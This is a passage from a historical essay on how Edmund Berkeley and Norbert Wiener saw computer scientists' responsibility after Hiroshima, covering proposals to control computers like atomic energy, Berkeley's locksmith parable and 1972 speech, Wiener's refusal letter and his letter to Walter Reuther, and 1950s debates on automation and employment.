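According to *The Manhattan Project*, neither side changed its position over the next six months. The Soviet Union would not give up its veto and abstained when the commission voted at the end of December, on the grounds that the plan did not prohibit the bomb. The United States would not surrender its bombs without adequate controls. By early 1947 the plan was dead, though token debate continued into 1948. Better drafting might not have saved it. Soviet documents in the University of Maryland Digital Archive's *Baruch Plan for International Control of Atomic Energy* indicate that Stalin and his foreign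 minister, Molotov, did not necessarily think agreement was possible or even desirable.

Berkeley cited neither plan. His chapter names the American Atomic Energy Commission and the United Nations, but the book's index of names does not list Acheson, Lilienthal or Baruch. He almost certainly knew of the negotiations, and his world agency resembles the one under negotiation. His remark that the United Nations lacked power also fits what had happened, though he did not say he was referring to it.

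The resemblance is only partial. Berkeley relied on inspection, which Lilienthal's group had judged inadequate by itself, and he proposed no punishments. The atomic rule was supposed to work even if the operator of a safe plant had bad intentions, whereas Berkeley based his agency on the assumption that everyone was reasonable, which would leave much less to guard against.

### A payroll computer under the atomic rule

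Suppose that an insurance company in 1949 owned an automatic computer, used it for the payroll by day and rented it to a missile designer at night. A general-purpose machine could do both jobs. For an employee who has worked 40 hours at $1.50 an hour, the computer multiplies 40 by $1.50 to get $60.00, multiplies that by the 1% that American workers then paid towards social security, and subtracts the resulting $0.60, leaving $59.40.

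At night the computer follows a missile climbing at 3,000 feet a second. Gravity reduces this speed by 32 feet a second every second, so to find the speed a tenth of a second later, the computer multiplies 32 by 0.1 and subtracts the result from 3,000, leaving 2,996.8. A real calculation would include air resistance and the motor's thrust and would repeat the step thousands of times, but it would still consist of additions, subtractions, multiplications and comparisons, all of which a payroll also needs.

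Under the atomic rule, a plant is dangerous if, as it stands or after a subtle alteration, it solves one of the main problems of making the weapon. For a guided missile, these might be the motor, the warhead and the guidance. A computer solves part of the guidance problem, and the only alteration it needs is a new program. An insurance company's payroll computer is therefore dangerous under the rule even though the company has no rocket motors, just as a uranium mine was dangerous even without a bomb factory.

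Neither of the atomic exemptions works for computers. Half the critical amount of plutonium will never explode, but a computer running at half the speed still finishes the same calculation in twice the time. Problem Hippo, the Los Alamos calculation that Kobler described, was to take 150 hours on IBM's large machine in New York. A computer ten times slower would have needed about nine weeks of continuous running, which would inconvenience a weapons laboratory but not stop it. Limiting memory would work better, since ENIAC's small memory had forced the team that ran the Super problem on it to simplify the physics. Even so, patient operators could keep intermediate results on punched cards.

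The manufacturer could do something like denaturing by permanently wiring the payroll program into the machine, so that it could still do the payroll but could not track a missile. The machine would then lose the flexible control over its operations that made it a mechanical brain by Berkeley's definition, and the company would need another machine for its premium bills. A competent technician could also undo the wiring without the elaborate plant needed to remove a denaturant.

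Applied strictly, the rule would have required an international authority to run the insurance company's payroll. This was physically possible in 1949, when the world had only a handful of large computers. But it would have been the kind of complete monopoly that Lilienthal's group had rejected for atomic energy, and it would have become harder to maintain as businesses bought more machines.

Berkeley's own scheme would instead have inspectors leave the computer with its owner and look at the problems, allowing the payroll and stopping or supervising the missile work. This is a more sensible distinction, but it is seldom clear from a problem what it is for. IBM's mathematicians did not know what Problem Hippo was for, and the Mark I group at Harvard had worked on the atomic bomb without realising it. An inspector who saw only the numbers would have to ask the customer what they meant and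 trust the answer, and the atomic rule was supposed to make that kind of trust unnecessary.

The scheme works better where it encloses the missile itself. A missile factory is large and makes something recognisable, and it cannot switch to payroll in the evening. (Von Neumann later denied that anyone could separate dangerous technology from useful technology by sorting of this kind.)

### The locksmith's responsibility

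After 1949 Berkeley worked mainly on the parts of his plan that did not need the government. He founded a magazine, *Computers and Automation*, in 1951, and he sold small computers and robots as educational kits. Longo reports that the mail-order robot kit cost $20 and that Berkeley expected people who built one to learn sound reasoning and apply it to social questions. Berkeley also kept his distance from military work. In a 1952 article he wrote that he knew little about deciphering machines because he did not want to be "contaminated with classified information".

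For some years he was cautious about saying more. In 1955 he told his Harvard classmates that he spoke less freely than he used to, because of Senator Joseph McCarthy and others who promoted "guilt by association". In January 1958, soon after the Soviet Union launched its first satellites, he asked the magazine's readers whether computers, hydrogen bombs and the missiles that carried them "with their computing brains" were a curse or a blessing. He also asked what responsibility scientists had for what they produced. Many readers replied, but about half of them did not think the subject was their concern.

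Berkeley answered them in the May 1958 issue of Computers and Automation with a parable signed with his pseudonym, Neil Macdonald. A stranger offers a locksmith a large sum to make a key to a safe. He will not say whose safe it is, and he insists that the locksmith travel there blindfolded. The locksmith accepts, reasoning that the stranger would otherwise hire someone else. Several years later the locksmith opens the safe. The stranger takes out a guidance mechanism for flying weapons, some as small as a wasp, that can find and kill any person or destroy any city. He then orders the world to obey him. The same issue included articles on power supplies and on a computer that handled bank accounts.

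Berkeley argued that the law expects a locksmith to check that his customer has a right to open the safe, and to take more care the more valuable the contents are. He compared locksmiths to the three groups who made the warheads, motors and guidance systems of intercontinental missiles. The third group were computer scientists, and he thought they had no more right than the others to ignore how their work would be used. He took his account of criminal war from the Nuremberg judgment. Baruch had wanted to apply the Nuremberg principles to people who broke an atomic treaty, but Berkeley applied them to engineers even though no treaty was in force.

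The parable works better as a warning than as an argument. The locksmith does not know who his customer is, but an American who designed missile guidance in 1958 knew he was working for his own government, which had a legal right to the work. The disagreement was about whether the government's purpose was wrong, and checking whether the customer owns the safe does not settle that.

Berkeley's locksmith also offers the most common excuse, that someone else would do the job anyway, and the parable doesn't answer it well enough. The locksmith is still to blame, but one refusal does little to prevent the weapon while other locksmiths are available. Only the profession acting together could make a difference. Berkeley seems to have seen this, because he ended by calling for a committee.

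### A committee on computer people

In June 1958 Berkeley asked the Association for Computing Machinery to set up a committee on the social responsibilities of computer people. He pointed to the atomic scientists, who had accepted a special responsibility and published the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*. He also returned to the second danger in his book, unemployment, and asked whether computers could help to reduce it in that year's recession.

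The committee had four members. Its chairman, Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania, wrote at the start that he saw the association's function as purely scientific, and that scientists should find out what computers could do regardless of whether others used them for good or ill. He also warned that many of the association's members did government work and that questions of patriotism would arise. Arvid Jacobson, a mathematician at Wayne State University, thought that loyalty to one's country came before loyalty to the United Nations. Berkeley wanted the committee to consider the interests of computer people in every country. The fourth member, Mel Shader of IBM, drafted the statement.

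One objection in the committee was that people would make weapons with or without computers. Berkeley replied that the more interesting cases were those in which the computer made a difference. His example was a machine, not yet built, that would hold a description of a person's needs and interests and choose what that person read. It would involve no missile factory or military calculation, so the fence he had proposed in 1949 would probably not have enclosed it.

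The committee finished its report in November. It concluded that computer people could not rightly ignore their responsibilities, delegate them, fail to think about them or avoid choosing between them when they conflicted. In discussion, the members had also come close to a rule for sorting work. They thought some classes of work were obviously desirable and others obviously undesirable, with a large middle ground that nobody could classify clearly. The atomic consultants had assigned this sorting to an international authority with its own experts, whereas each computer scientist had to do it for himself.

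The committee's examples on the desirable side included research on the causes of cancer, the control of city traffic and the mechanical translation of scientific papers. For the undesirable side, it quoted William Pickering, the head of the Jet Propulsion Laboratory, who expected that a radar set, a telephone circuit and a computer would one day decide to destroy an enemy nation, with no time for a person to check the calculation. Longo takes this as a condemnation of missile guidance systems in general. Pickering's words support a narrower reading, because they concern a machine that decides to launch the missiles. Someone could object to that and still accept a machine that steers them.

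The report did not bind anyone. The members had agreed that their assignment did not include recommending an official position for the association. In December the association's council put off the question because it had not had enough time to study the report. It accepted the report in March 1959 and kept the committee "on a stand-by basis". Members discussed the subject again at the association's meeting in August 1960.

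### The 1972 speech

In August 1972 the association held a dinner in Boston for its 25th anniversary and honoured Berkeley as its founder. The organisers had asked him to speak about the future under the title "Horizons". Some members had objected to inviting him because they knew his opinions from the magazine.

He spoke for less than seven minutes. He said people who worked on military uses of computers should leave their jobs, and he was ashamed of his own profession for its part in the Vietnam War. He called it a "gross neglect of responsibility" that the association had no committees to investigate whether particular applications were good or evil. He also predicted that mankind would be extinct within 500 years, citing nuclear weapons and rising carbon dioxide in the air, and called for an association "for the Prevention of Doomsday".

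The audience grew more restless as Berkeley became more specific. When he accused the computer company Honeywell of "atrocity engineering" for designing antipersonnel bombs, Grace Hopper walked out, and several other prominent members followed her. Hopper was a naval officer and programming pioneer who had worked with Berkeley in Aiken's laboratory at Harvard. Longo's account draws heavily on Eric Weiss, the toastmaster, who proposed a toast to Berkeley after the speech. According to the IEEE Computer Society's biography of Berkeley, some of those who left worked for the firms and military agencies he had criticised, and the association never referred to the speech in public.

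Berkeley was free to say such things because he worked for himself. In the October 1972 issue of Computers and Automation, he told readers that "you cannot be fired if you own 80% of the business". Most of the people he had told to resign had no such protection. But the magazine's circulation had fallen from 17,000 to about 7,500 in two and a half years, and its annual advertising income had dropped from about $70,000 to less than $4,000. He blamed competition, job losses in the industry and the photocopier. His telephone surveys suggested that only 3 to 5% of lapsed subscribers had left because of the controversial articles he had been printing since 1970, though these were his own figures and he had a reason to prefer that explanation.

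The sources suggest that Berkeley's emphasis shifted from guarding machines to the conduct of the people who made them. In 1949 he wanted agencies to guard missiles, factories and calculations, and by 1958 he was asking engineers to judge their customers. This was probably because the Department of Defense, which he had once proposed as the guard, had become the customer he worried about most, though he did not give this reason himself.

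The change was one of degree. The 1949 chapter had already opened with the point that scientists must consider what their discoveries may lead to, and it ended with an appeal to individuals. In 1972 he still wanted committees to examine how people used computers, but these would now belong to the profession and have no inspectors.

Berkeley later renamed the magazine Computers and People, and its March 1976 cover listed his article "The Social Responsibilities of Computer People". In the last issue he contributed to, in early 1988, he warned that after a nuclear war there would be "zero computer field and zero people".

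## Norbert Wiener on the scientist's responsibility after Hiroshima

More than eleven years before Berkeley published his parable of the locksmith, Norbert Wiener refused to send a copy of one of his wartime papers to a research scientist who was working on guided missiles at a large aircraft company. Wiener had written the paper for the National Defense Research Committee, which organised civilian research on weapons. He drew other scientists' attention to his reply, and the Atlantic Monthly printed it in January 1947 as *A Scientist Rebels*.

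### The refusal

Scholars customarily gave scientific information to anyone who seriously asked for it. Wiener thought the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki had forced scientists to reconsider this custom by making it clear that providing information "is not a necessarily innocent act". In his view, the scientists who worked on the atomic bomb had ended up giving unlimited power to the people they least trusted with it. He thought that, given the state of civilisation at the time, spreading information about a weapon made it practically certain that the weapon would be used. He concluded that scientists had to consider who wanted information and why.

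The armed forces already limited what scientists could tell one another, sometimes within a single project. Wiener thought that continuing this secrecy in peacetime would make scientists totally irresponsible and eventually kill science. He admitted that he was now censoring his own ideas, but wrote that he would not accept "a censorship in which I do not participate". Congress had written that kind of censorship into law the previous summer, when the Atomic Energy Act created "restricted data", though Wiener did not mention the Act.

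Another of his arguments applied only to missiles. He called the guided missile a still imperfect supplement to the atomic bomb, and claimed that it could only kill foreign civilians indiscriminately and would protect nobody at home. This is the weakest argument in the letter, because in 1945 the US Army had begun developing Nike, a guided missile for shooting down bombers, and Wiener's own wartime research had been meant to help gunners do the same.

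Wiener knew that his refusal would not stop the project. The government owned the paper, and he told the enquirer to ask there. Fenwick (1947), in *Pure Science*, a column in the Trotskyist weekly Labor Action, called the refusal honourable but "of limited utility", and conceded that critics with lower moral standards had the better logic. In March, Fenwick had praised the letter as the credo of an honest and courageous man.

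The criticism is fair if Wiener's purpose was to delay missiles, but his stated purpose was narrower. He did not want to take part in bombing defenceless people, and he wanted other scientists to know what he had done so that they could decide for themselves. He also wrote that he did not expect to publish any future work that could do damage in the hands of "irresponsible militarists".

Wiener would have found that rule hard to keep. *The Ontology of the Enemy* (Galison, 1994) traces how he came to see his anti-aircraft predictor as a model of the enemy airman's mind, then of the Allied gunner's, and later of human feedback in general. Cybernetics grew out of this work on a weapon, and much of it remained useful to weapons designers. In 1949 Wiener himself published a book on the mathematics of prediction.

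Wiener did not think pure mathematicians could escape the problem either. His former teacher G. H. Hardy had written in 1940 that real mathematics has no effect on war. Steve Heims, in his introduction to a 1989 reprint of Wiener's *The Human Use of Human Beings* (1950), quotes Wiener's reply that this was "pure escapism". Wiener thought an effective mathematician was likely to change society whatever his motives, and was as dangerous as a potential armourer.

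### "Another social potentiality"

Wiener compared automatic machines with the atomic bomb in the introduction to *Cybernetics*, which he wrote in 1947 and published the following year. A website has reprinted the relevant pages as *The Dilemma of a Scientist in the Age of Cybernetics* (1948). They begin with Wiener's claim that a fast computer was in principle an ideal central nervous system for automatic control. It could take its input from photoelectric cells and thermometers and use its output to run motors, while gauges measured what the motors had done and fed the results back to the computer.

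He then wrote that "long before Nagasaki" and public awareness of the atomic bomb, he had seen in such machines another social potential of unheard-of importance "for good and for evil". In the 1954 edition of his later book, he said that by 1940 he was convinced the automatic factory was on the horizon and had told the engineer Vannevar Bush so. Both statements are recollections, but plausible ones, because he was advising Bush on computing machines at the time.

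Wiener therefore published the comparison a year before Berkeley did, and made a stronger claim about its scale. Berkeley feared that antisocial people would gain control of the machines, whereas in these pages Wiener worried most about the harm an automatic factory would do while working exactly as its lawful owner intended.

Wiener thought such a factory could be built as soon as people were willing to put as much effort into it as they had put into radar during the war. It would give humanity a new collection of mechanical slaves, which might be a good thing, since the machines would take over unpleasant work without the cruelty of human slavery. But anyone who competes with slave labour has to accept its conditions, and Wiener called competition the key word. He objected to judging the machines by the money they saved, which he said was the creed of the National Association of Manufacturers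 and The Saturday Evening Post.

Wiener argued that the first industrial revolution had devalued the human arm, because no pick-and-shovel labourer could live on a wage low enough to compete with a steam shovel. He expected the modern one to devalue the brain, "at least in its simpler and more routine decisions". Skilled scientists and administrators might survive it, as skilled carpenters and dressmakers had to some degree survived the first. But once it was complete, the average person would have nothing to sell that was worth buying.

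Wiener's answer was a society based on values other than buying and selling. He expected reaching it to take a good deal of planning and struggle, and hoped the struggle would be one of ideas.

Wiener did not think scientists could avoid the problem by preventing the machines from being built. The new techniques "belong to the age", he wrote, and if responsible people suppressed their own work, the most irresponsible and venal engineers would develop the subject instead. He thought scientists could make sure that a large public understood what was coming, and could confine their own research to fields far from war and exploitation, such as physiology and psychology. Some of his colleagues hoped that a better understanding of man and society would outweigh what cybernetics contributed to the concentration of power, but Wiener called this "a very slight hope".

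This seems inconsistent with the missile letter. If withholding knowledge only hands a subject to worse people, it is unclear why he withheld the paper. The best explanation is that Wiener saw no good use for a guided missile and many for an automatic factory. In his view, refusing to help with missiles did the public no harm, whereas silence about automation would leave the public unprepared. But missiles and factories both depend on feedback, so the distinction rests on the customer's purpose rather than the mathematics.

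### The letter to Walter Reuther

Wiener wanted trade unions to be among the first to know. Before finishing *Cybernetics*, he spoke to one or two senior people in the Congress of Industrial Organizations, a federation of American unions. They listened sympathetically but agreed with him that union officials knew about wages and shop disputes and were unprepared for larger questions about the future of labour.

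In 1949 a leading industrial corporation asked Wiener whether it should start making automatic control mechanisms. He refused unconditionally to advise it, and on 13 August he wrote to Walter Reuther, the president of the United Automobile Workers. A website reproduces the letter as *Father of Cybernetics Norbert Wiener's Letter to UAW President Walter Reuther* (1949).

The letter contains the technical advice that Wiener had withheld from the company. He would build a small, cheap, fast computer, connect it to instruments and motors, and feed the motors' actual positions back into it. Engineers would then adapt it to a particular industry by "taping" it, the period's word for programming. Manufacturers could mass-produce the apparatus, and it would lead to factories without employees, such as an automatic car assembly line. He thought the resulting unemployment "can only be disastrous" under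 the existing industrial system. He guessed that a critical situation would arise within ten to twenty years, or within two if a war made it urgent to replace workers who had joined the forces.

Wiener suggested that the union might "steal a march" on the corporations by helping to produce the machines and securing the profits for an organization dedicated to the benefit of labour. The union might instead decide to suppress the ideas completely. He promised to support either policy loyally and without payment, but warned that his own silence would not keep others quiet, because the ideas were "very much in the air".

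Wiener's offer to help with suppression is surprising, since he had called suppression futile the year before. He probably had not changed his mind, because the warning repeats the earlier argument. He seems to have thought that the people who stood to lose their jobs should decide, even if they chose something he expected to fail.

Wiener told Reuther that if the union was not interested, he would have to look for an industrial group with a liberal and honest labour policy, but that he knew of none both honest enough to trust with the ideas and strong enough to keep control of them. According to SNAC's archive record *Norbert Wiener papers*, their correspondence runs to 1952. Reuther later discussed automation in public testimony.

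### The newspaper essay and the forecast of ruin

In 1949, the New York Times also asked Wiener to describe what "the ultimate machine age" would be like. Markoff, a Times reporter who told the story nearly 64 years later, writes that the Sunday editor, Lester Markel, disliked the first draft and asked for another. The paper then asked for the first draft back to combine it with the second. Wiener was in Mexico and the draft was in his office at MIT, so he gave up. A scholar found the essay among his papers in December 2012.

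In the surviving version, *The Machine Age* (1949), Wiener presented the computer as ordinary before describing its dangers. A person multiplying on paper follows memorised rules. An abacus represents the same numbers with balls on a wire, a desk calculator builds the rules into its mechanism, and an electronic computer is a much faster and more complicated desk calculator. In his view, these devices did not replace true thought, because routine arithmetic had never required any. But much paid work was equally routine, and Wiener's rough rule was that a machine could take over any task whose steps people understood well enough to spell out.

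Wiener warned that the machines could reduce the economic value of a routine factory worker until he was "not worth hiring at any price". If they were combined with the way the factory system already valued people, they would bring an industrial revolution of "unmitigated cruelty". He also warned that a machine that learns has some independence, and that each degree of independence might let it defy its makers' wishes. He illustrated this with stories about wishes, which he used again in later writings. Readers in 1949 did not see the essay, so it is evidence of what he thought but had no part in the debate.

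On 18 August 1950, three days before Wiener's book was published, the Brooklyn Daily Eagle ran a report, reprinted on the website Afflictor, which began by saying that if Russia did not ruin the United States, the robots would. It said Wiener predicted that Moscow and the new mechanical brains might prove unwitting allies in driving the country into a "decade or more of ruin and despair". In the report, this prediction depends on a conflict with Russia, which would bring the automatic factory sooner, and on the nation misusing the machines, though the phrase sounds unconditional when quoted alone.

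### The automatic factory and the atom in *The Human Use of Human Beings*

Wiener devoted a chapter to the factory. Large computers cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, but he attributed much of this to designing each one from scratch. He thought a standard model good enough to control a factory would probably cost a few thousand. It would take over low-level judgements in the office as well as on the production line. Corner groceries and garages would be safe from automation because they were too small or their work too varied, and weather and changing crops would partly protect farms.

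Wiener's price illustrates the argument about slave labour. If a $5,000 machine lasts five years and does the work of one man, it costs $1,000 a year, or 50 cents for each of 2,000 working hours, excluding the motors, gauges and power. A man earning $1.50 an hour would have to give up two-thirds of his pay to compete with it. If the machine did the work of ten men, each of them would have to accept five cents an hour.

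Wiener now expected the new tools to come into wide use in ten to twenty years, or in less than five if there was a war with a major power like Russia. Unless they were handled intelligently, he thought, they would cause unemployment that made the 1930s depression "seem a pleasant joke". He expected industrialists to install whatever yielded a quick profit and leave the public to deal with the damage.

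Wiener then compared the factory with atomic energy again, more substantively than in *Cybernetics*. He thought the use of atomic energy for bombs had been allowed to compromise its long-term potential to replace coal and oil. He added that atomic bombs "do not compete with power companies", implying that business had little reason to object. He expected the pursuit of immediate profit to spoil the benefits of automatic machinery in the same way. The parallel is about how institutions choose between the uses of an invention, so it holds whether or not a factory can do as much harm as a bomb.

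Wiener thought people usually needed a long time to see the full importance of an invention. Engineers had first taken the vacuum tube for an extra part in telephone circuits. Similarly, he thought the effect of atomic energy on mankind was yet to be assessed, although many observers insisted that it was merely another weapon.

### Dubarle's governing machine

Reviewing *Cybernetics* in *Le Monde* on 28 December 1948, the Dominican friar Père Dubarle imagined a *machine à gouverner*, or governing machine, that would help to run a country. It would collect information on matters such as production and markets, combine it with the average psychology of human beings, and calculate how a situation would most probably develop. Wiener quoted him at length in *The Human Use of Human Beings*.

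Dubarle relied on game theory, the mathematics of choosing a strategy against opponents who are also choosing theirs. John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern had published the standard work on it. The machine would make the state the best-informed player in every game. The state could then offer everyone else a choice between immediate ruin and planned co-operation, without needing violence.

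Dubarle did not think the machine was close. He compared human affairs to a game whose rules are incomplete and change as people react to the results, and he cited the Gallup Poll's failure to predict the 1948 American election. He thought the machine's predictions could be stable only if a skilled player exploited the ignorance of the masses, or if people had enough goodwill to leave decisions to a privileged few. He feared a world state in which deliberate injustice was the only way to keep most people statistically happy.

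Wiener agreed about the danger but thought it came from a person or group using such machines to increase their control over everyone else. He denied that the machine would seize power for itself, because it was far too crude and had less than a thousandth of a human being's independent purpose. Political leaders might also do without machines and govern by techniques that were just as indifferent to human possibilities. Wiener thought men on both sides of the Cold War were already acting as a sort of governing machine by forming policy mechanically with the help of game theory.

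Freethink's *AI doomerism isn't new. Meet the original alarmist* presents Wiener as a forerunner of today's fears about AI. That fits some of his warnings about learning machines, but in the chapter on Dubarle he is mainly alarmed by governments, armies and corporations, which he called machines of flesh and blood.

Wiener wrote that Americans had boasted of their "know-how" ever since they had "the misfortune to discover the atomic bomb", but had very little "know-what", the ability to decide what their purposes should be. He gave the example of an engineer who bought an expensive player piano and cared only about its mechanism. He endorsed Dubarle's suggestion to add anthropologists and a philosopher to the teams working on cybernetics.

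### What changed between 1950 and 1954

Wiener announced the 1950 edition as a protest against the inhuman use of human beings. The 1954 edition is organised around the philosophical view that probability governs the universe. Heims, who compared the two, finds the later one tighter and less political, and regrets the loss of the original's bluntness.

The largest political cut came at the end. In 1950 Wiener had accused American conservatives of copying the methods of the Communist Party and the Catholic Church without the faith behind them. He compared the FBI to the Soviet secret police and attacked an "Inquisition of Teachers' Oaths and of Congressional Committees". The 1954 text omits most of these pages. Heims connects the change with the politics of that year, when Robert Oppenheimer lost his security clearance, and is not surprised that a publisher would prefer a different focus.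 He cites no document showing that the publisher asked for the change. Wiener was busy with a lecture tour of India and other projects, but he must have agreed to the cuts.

The economic chapter kept its forecasts of ten to twenty years and of a depression worse than that of the 1930s. It uses the phrase "disastrous confusion" for the transitional period, and the phrase "ruin and despair" does not appear. Wiener added that he had attended two large meetings with business managers since 1950, had found many of them aware of their social obligations, and no longer felt "as thoroughly pessimistic". Managers had also taken an interest in him. TIME's *Come the Revolution* describes him as guest of honour at a dinner of the Society for the Advancement of Management. He had become more hopeful about managers' intentions, but he did not withdraw his account of what the machines could do.

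### Values in place of a fence

Wiener's remedy differs from Berkeley's mainly in who has to be trustworthy. Berkeley had proposed in 1949 that the Department of Defense keep missile work under close control. The military was the customer Wiener least wanted to supply, and in his view military control would have protected the wrong people. He relied instead on scientists choosing who received their knowledge, on a public that understood it, and on a society that valued people for more than their labour.

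This remedy has an advantage for a technology made of ideas and ordinary parts. The atomic planners of 1946 could put uranium mines under an authority, but no one could do that with the principle of feedback. The remedy also works, in a small way, without an international agreement, since Wiener could refuse an aircraft company on his own.

Wiener's approach is weak because it depends entirely on intentions, and he had explained why this was a problem. Another engineer could take the work he refused. Nor did he limit who received his ideas for long. He told Reuther in confidence how to build an automatic factory, then described the same arrangement in a book that any manufacturer could buy. Publishing was consistent with his wish to warn the public, but it gave labour at most a year's head start.

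Wiener's proposal to Reuther comes closest to an institution. If a union-backed organization had made the control machines, workers would have shared in the profits from the machines that replaced them. Berkeley wanted to reach a similar result by regulating profits, which would have covered every manufacturer. Under Wiener's proposal, the union's competitors could still have sold the same machines and kept the profits.

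### The test of the economic forecast

Wiener's forecast of mass unemployment did not come true in the period he gave. He expected the critical situation within ten to twenty years of 1949 or 1950, so by about 1970 at the latest. Average yearly unemployment in the United States never reached 7% between 1950 and 1970, compared with roughly a quarter of the labour force in 1933. His shorter forecast is harder to test. The Korean War, which began two months before his book came out, did not produce the automatic factory, but he had specified a war with Russia.

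Wiener did not concede the point. In the new preface to the second edition of *Cybernetics* (1961), he wrote that the dangers he had warned of had "risen well above the horizon". In his last book, *God and Golem, Inc.* (1964), he called unemployment from automation "no longer conjectural". Machines had taken over some jobs by then, but the US unemployment rate in 1964 was a little over 5%, far from the disaster he had forecast.

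Samuel (1981), commenting on a milder paper that Wiener had written in 1952, explained why the automatic factory was taking longer than expected. Arthur Samuel, a computer scientist known for his checkers-playing program, thought that Wiener, like most people at the time, had underestimated how hard it was to connect a computer to the physical world. Even the most menial factory jobs depend on eyesight, which engineers in 1981 were only beginning to reproduce. Wiener had treated this problem as solved in his book, writing that the machine's "sense organs" already existed. Information processing, meanwhile, had advanced much further than Wiener expected.

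Samuel's final judgement is not entirely clear. In what appears to be an earlier draft in the same computer file, he wrote that the automatic factory was on its way and that Wiener's assessment of its social impact was "still valid". In the version under his own heading, he omits this and calls Wiener's fears "largely unjustified".

Wiener predicted ruin if people introduced the machines without changing how they valued human labour. This condition was largely met, since American industry went on buying labour and machinery in the market throughout the period, but the ruin did not come. His defenders therefore can't easily explain the failed forecast by pointing out that it was conditional.

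A better reply separates the question of when the automatic factory would arrive from the question of what it would do to workers. Wiener argued that workers who have only routine judgement to sell will lose their income when a cheap machine can supply all of it. No such machine existed by 1970, for reasons Samuel's account of the difficulties explains. The low unemployment of those decades therefore shows that Wiener was wrong about how soon engineers could build the machine, but not what would happen if they did.

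Even so, the reply does not support Wiener's whole argument. He assumed that a worker displaced from one routine job would find nothing else to sell. Samuel observed that computers would have displaced many more office workers if the growing economy had not had an "insatiable demand" for data processing. In Berkeley's wartime figures, too, employment rose along with output per worker. Wiener did not explain why new demand would always fall short, and he said he was no expert on the economics. His argument required machines that could do the new jobs as cheaply as the old ones, but in 1950 he still exempted the corner garage from automation.

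## Automation and atomic energy as the two forces of a new industrial revolution

Wiener had exempted the corner garage from automation in 1950, and five years later a congressional subcommittee cited such garages as one reason for optimism. The subcommittee, under Wright Patman of Texas, held nine days of hearings in October 1955, the first in Congress on automation. In its report, *Automation and Technological Change* (Joint Committee on the Economic Report, 1955), the subcommittee argued that job losses in a car factory might be small compared with the enormous number of garage mechanics, service-station operators and salesmen who made their living from the cars.

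People who discussed automation in the early post-war years mostly argued about jobs and abundance. Many also mentioned atomic energy, but usually as a source of cheap power for automated factories.

### Factories without production workers

Eric Leaver and John Brown had described such a factory in "Machines Without Men", which Fortune published in November 1946. They argued that engineers could already build it with the sensing and control devices the war had made familiar. They proposed small general-purpose machines that each performed one function, such as gripping or cutting. A manufacturer could rearrange these when his product changed, instead of scrapping machines built to make only one product.

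John Diebold, a young management consultant, argued in his book *Automation* (1952) that manufacturers would gain most by redesigning the product and the process together, and much less by having machines copy manual work. He testified before Patman's subcommittee, which found that the newest industries did develop product and process at the same time.

The National Association of Manufacturers, which Wiener had criticised, made the hopeful case to the public in *Calling All Jobs* (1954), an introduction to "the automatic machine age". The association asked whether the new machine was Frankenstein or Eli Whitney, the inventor of the cotton gin. It answered that industry had always produced better machines and more jobs together, and would do so again by 1975.

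The word "automation" was not yet in standard dictionaries. One witness defined it for the subcommittee as the automatic handling of parts between stages of production, a definition that fits a conveyor system better than an electronic brain. The subcommittee thought feedback was the essential element, but it used "automation" for all new automatic and electronic processes and for rapid technical progress in general.

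### The peaceful atom and the automatic factory

The subcommittee wrote that the country was about to enter a new industrial age. It expected the peaceful use of atomic energy to enormously increase the supply of energy, electronics to improve people's control over machines, and computers to multiply their capacity for mental work. It quoted David Sarnoff, the head of the Radio Corporation of America, on electronics and atomic energy: "Never before have two such mighty forces been unleashed at the same time."

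This passage lists atomic energy beside automation without comparing them. Neither Sarnoff nor the subcommittee claimed that the two were equally dangerous or needed similar control. The subcommittee also listed solar power and transistors. It excluded defence because its parent committee was concerned with civilian employment, so the bomb was not part of its argument.

Automation and atomic energy fit together as parts of an industrial revolution. A steam engine replaced a worker's muscles but still needed someone to watch and control it. People expected atomic energy to supply far more power and automation to take over the watching. The subcommittee also described a more direct connection. Atomic materials were too dangerous to handle at close quarters, so the subcommittee thought nobody could have harnessed them without automatic processes.

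Lloyd Berkner came closest to a real comparison. He was a physicist and the president of Associated Universities, which ran the Brookhaven atomic laboratory. In *Public Interest and the Technological Revolution*, Berkner (1955) told students at Dartmouth College that the coming revolution would be to earlier ones "as an H-bomb to a firecracker". He said they would have to turn it to man's benefit, or it would destroy man. But he was describing the size of the whole revolution, in which he included atomic energy, plant breeding and medicine as well as automatic control, to which he gave two sentences. He also said that all scientific discovery could serve good or evil, which makes the atom an example of a general rule.

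In June 1956 the union leader Walter Reuther said that automation and nuclear energy could together create enough abundance to raise living standards and shorten the working week, as The Press reported in *Automation in U.S.* (1956). Reuters' *Another Industrial Revolution Predicted By American Labour*, from March of that year, describes other union leaders forecasting a "new industrial revolution" based on the same two technologies. George Meany, the head of the newly merged union federation, thought a 30-hour week would be needed to provide enough jobs.

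Reuther wanted atomic power sooner. He sat on a panel that advised Congress on the peaceful uses of atomic energy and added a separate opinion to its report. According to the union's newspaper, United Automobile Worker, he complained that the United States was "not moving with speed and determination", and thought speed could be decisive in the struggle with communism. He did not ask for automation to slow down, but he wanted the government to prepare for it.

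### How much labour the machines saved

Reuther told the subcommittee about an automatic engine-block line on which 41 workers did work that had once required 117. Time's *Automation* reports that he foresaw electronic controls operating entire plants and offices, and warned that without planning the country would drift into "mass unemployment and catastrophic depression". In the passages Time quoted, he spoke only about automation.

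His warning resembled the one in Wiener's 1949 letter. In a November 1954 report, the United Automobile Workers had already quoted Wiener's forecast of a depression worse than that of the 1930s, without naming him. Berkeley reprinted the report in Computers and Automation the following April and asked readers how a man should earn his living if a machine took his job.

The union had collected examples from newspapers and trade journals. The table lists them alongside Reuther's engine-block line and shows that they differ enormously. The last column is calculated from the other two, assuming that output stayed the same unless the figures show otherwise.

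| Work covered | Before | After | Output per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assembling 1,000 radios a day | 200 workers | 2 workers | 100 times |
| Machining one engine part | 38 pieces per man-hour | More than 750 | About 20 times |
| Engine-block line | 117 workers | 41 workers | 2.9 times |
| Foundry and engine divisions of a large car company | More than 23,000 workers | About 10,000 workers | 2.3 times |
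| Direct labour at Ford | 100% | 70–75% | 1.3–1.4 times |

The dramatic figures come from single machines or lines. Savings look much smaller across a whole division, because the new machine leaves many jobs there unchanged. Even so, the union reported one economist's forecast that American industry might be fully automated within a decade, and another's that one man would then do the work of five. If so, 200,000 people could match the output of the union's million members in the car industry. That would have required output per worker to grow by about 17% a year over the decade.

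Benjamin Fairless, chairman of US Steel, replied to Reuther the next day in a speech in Pennsylvania. He called the fears "just plain silly". Telephone companies had introduced dial phones, yet the number of operators had risen by 79% between 1940 and 1950, and the number of accountants by 71% despite office machines. Over the previous 15 years, he said, the population had grown by 22%, jobs by 35% and manufacturing employment by 73%.

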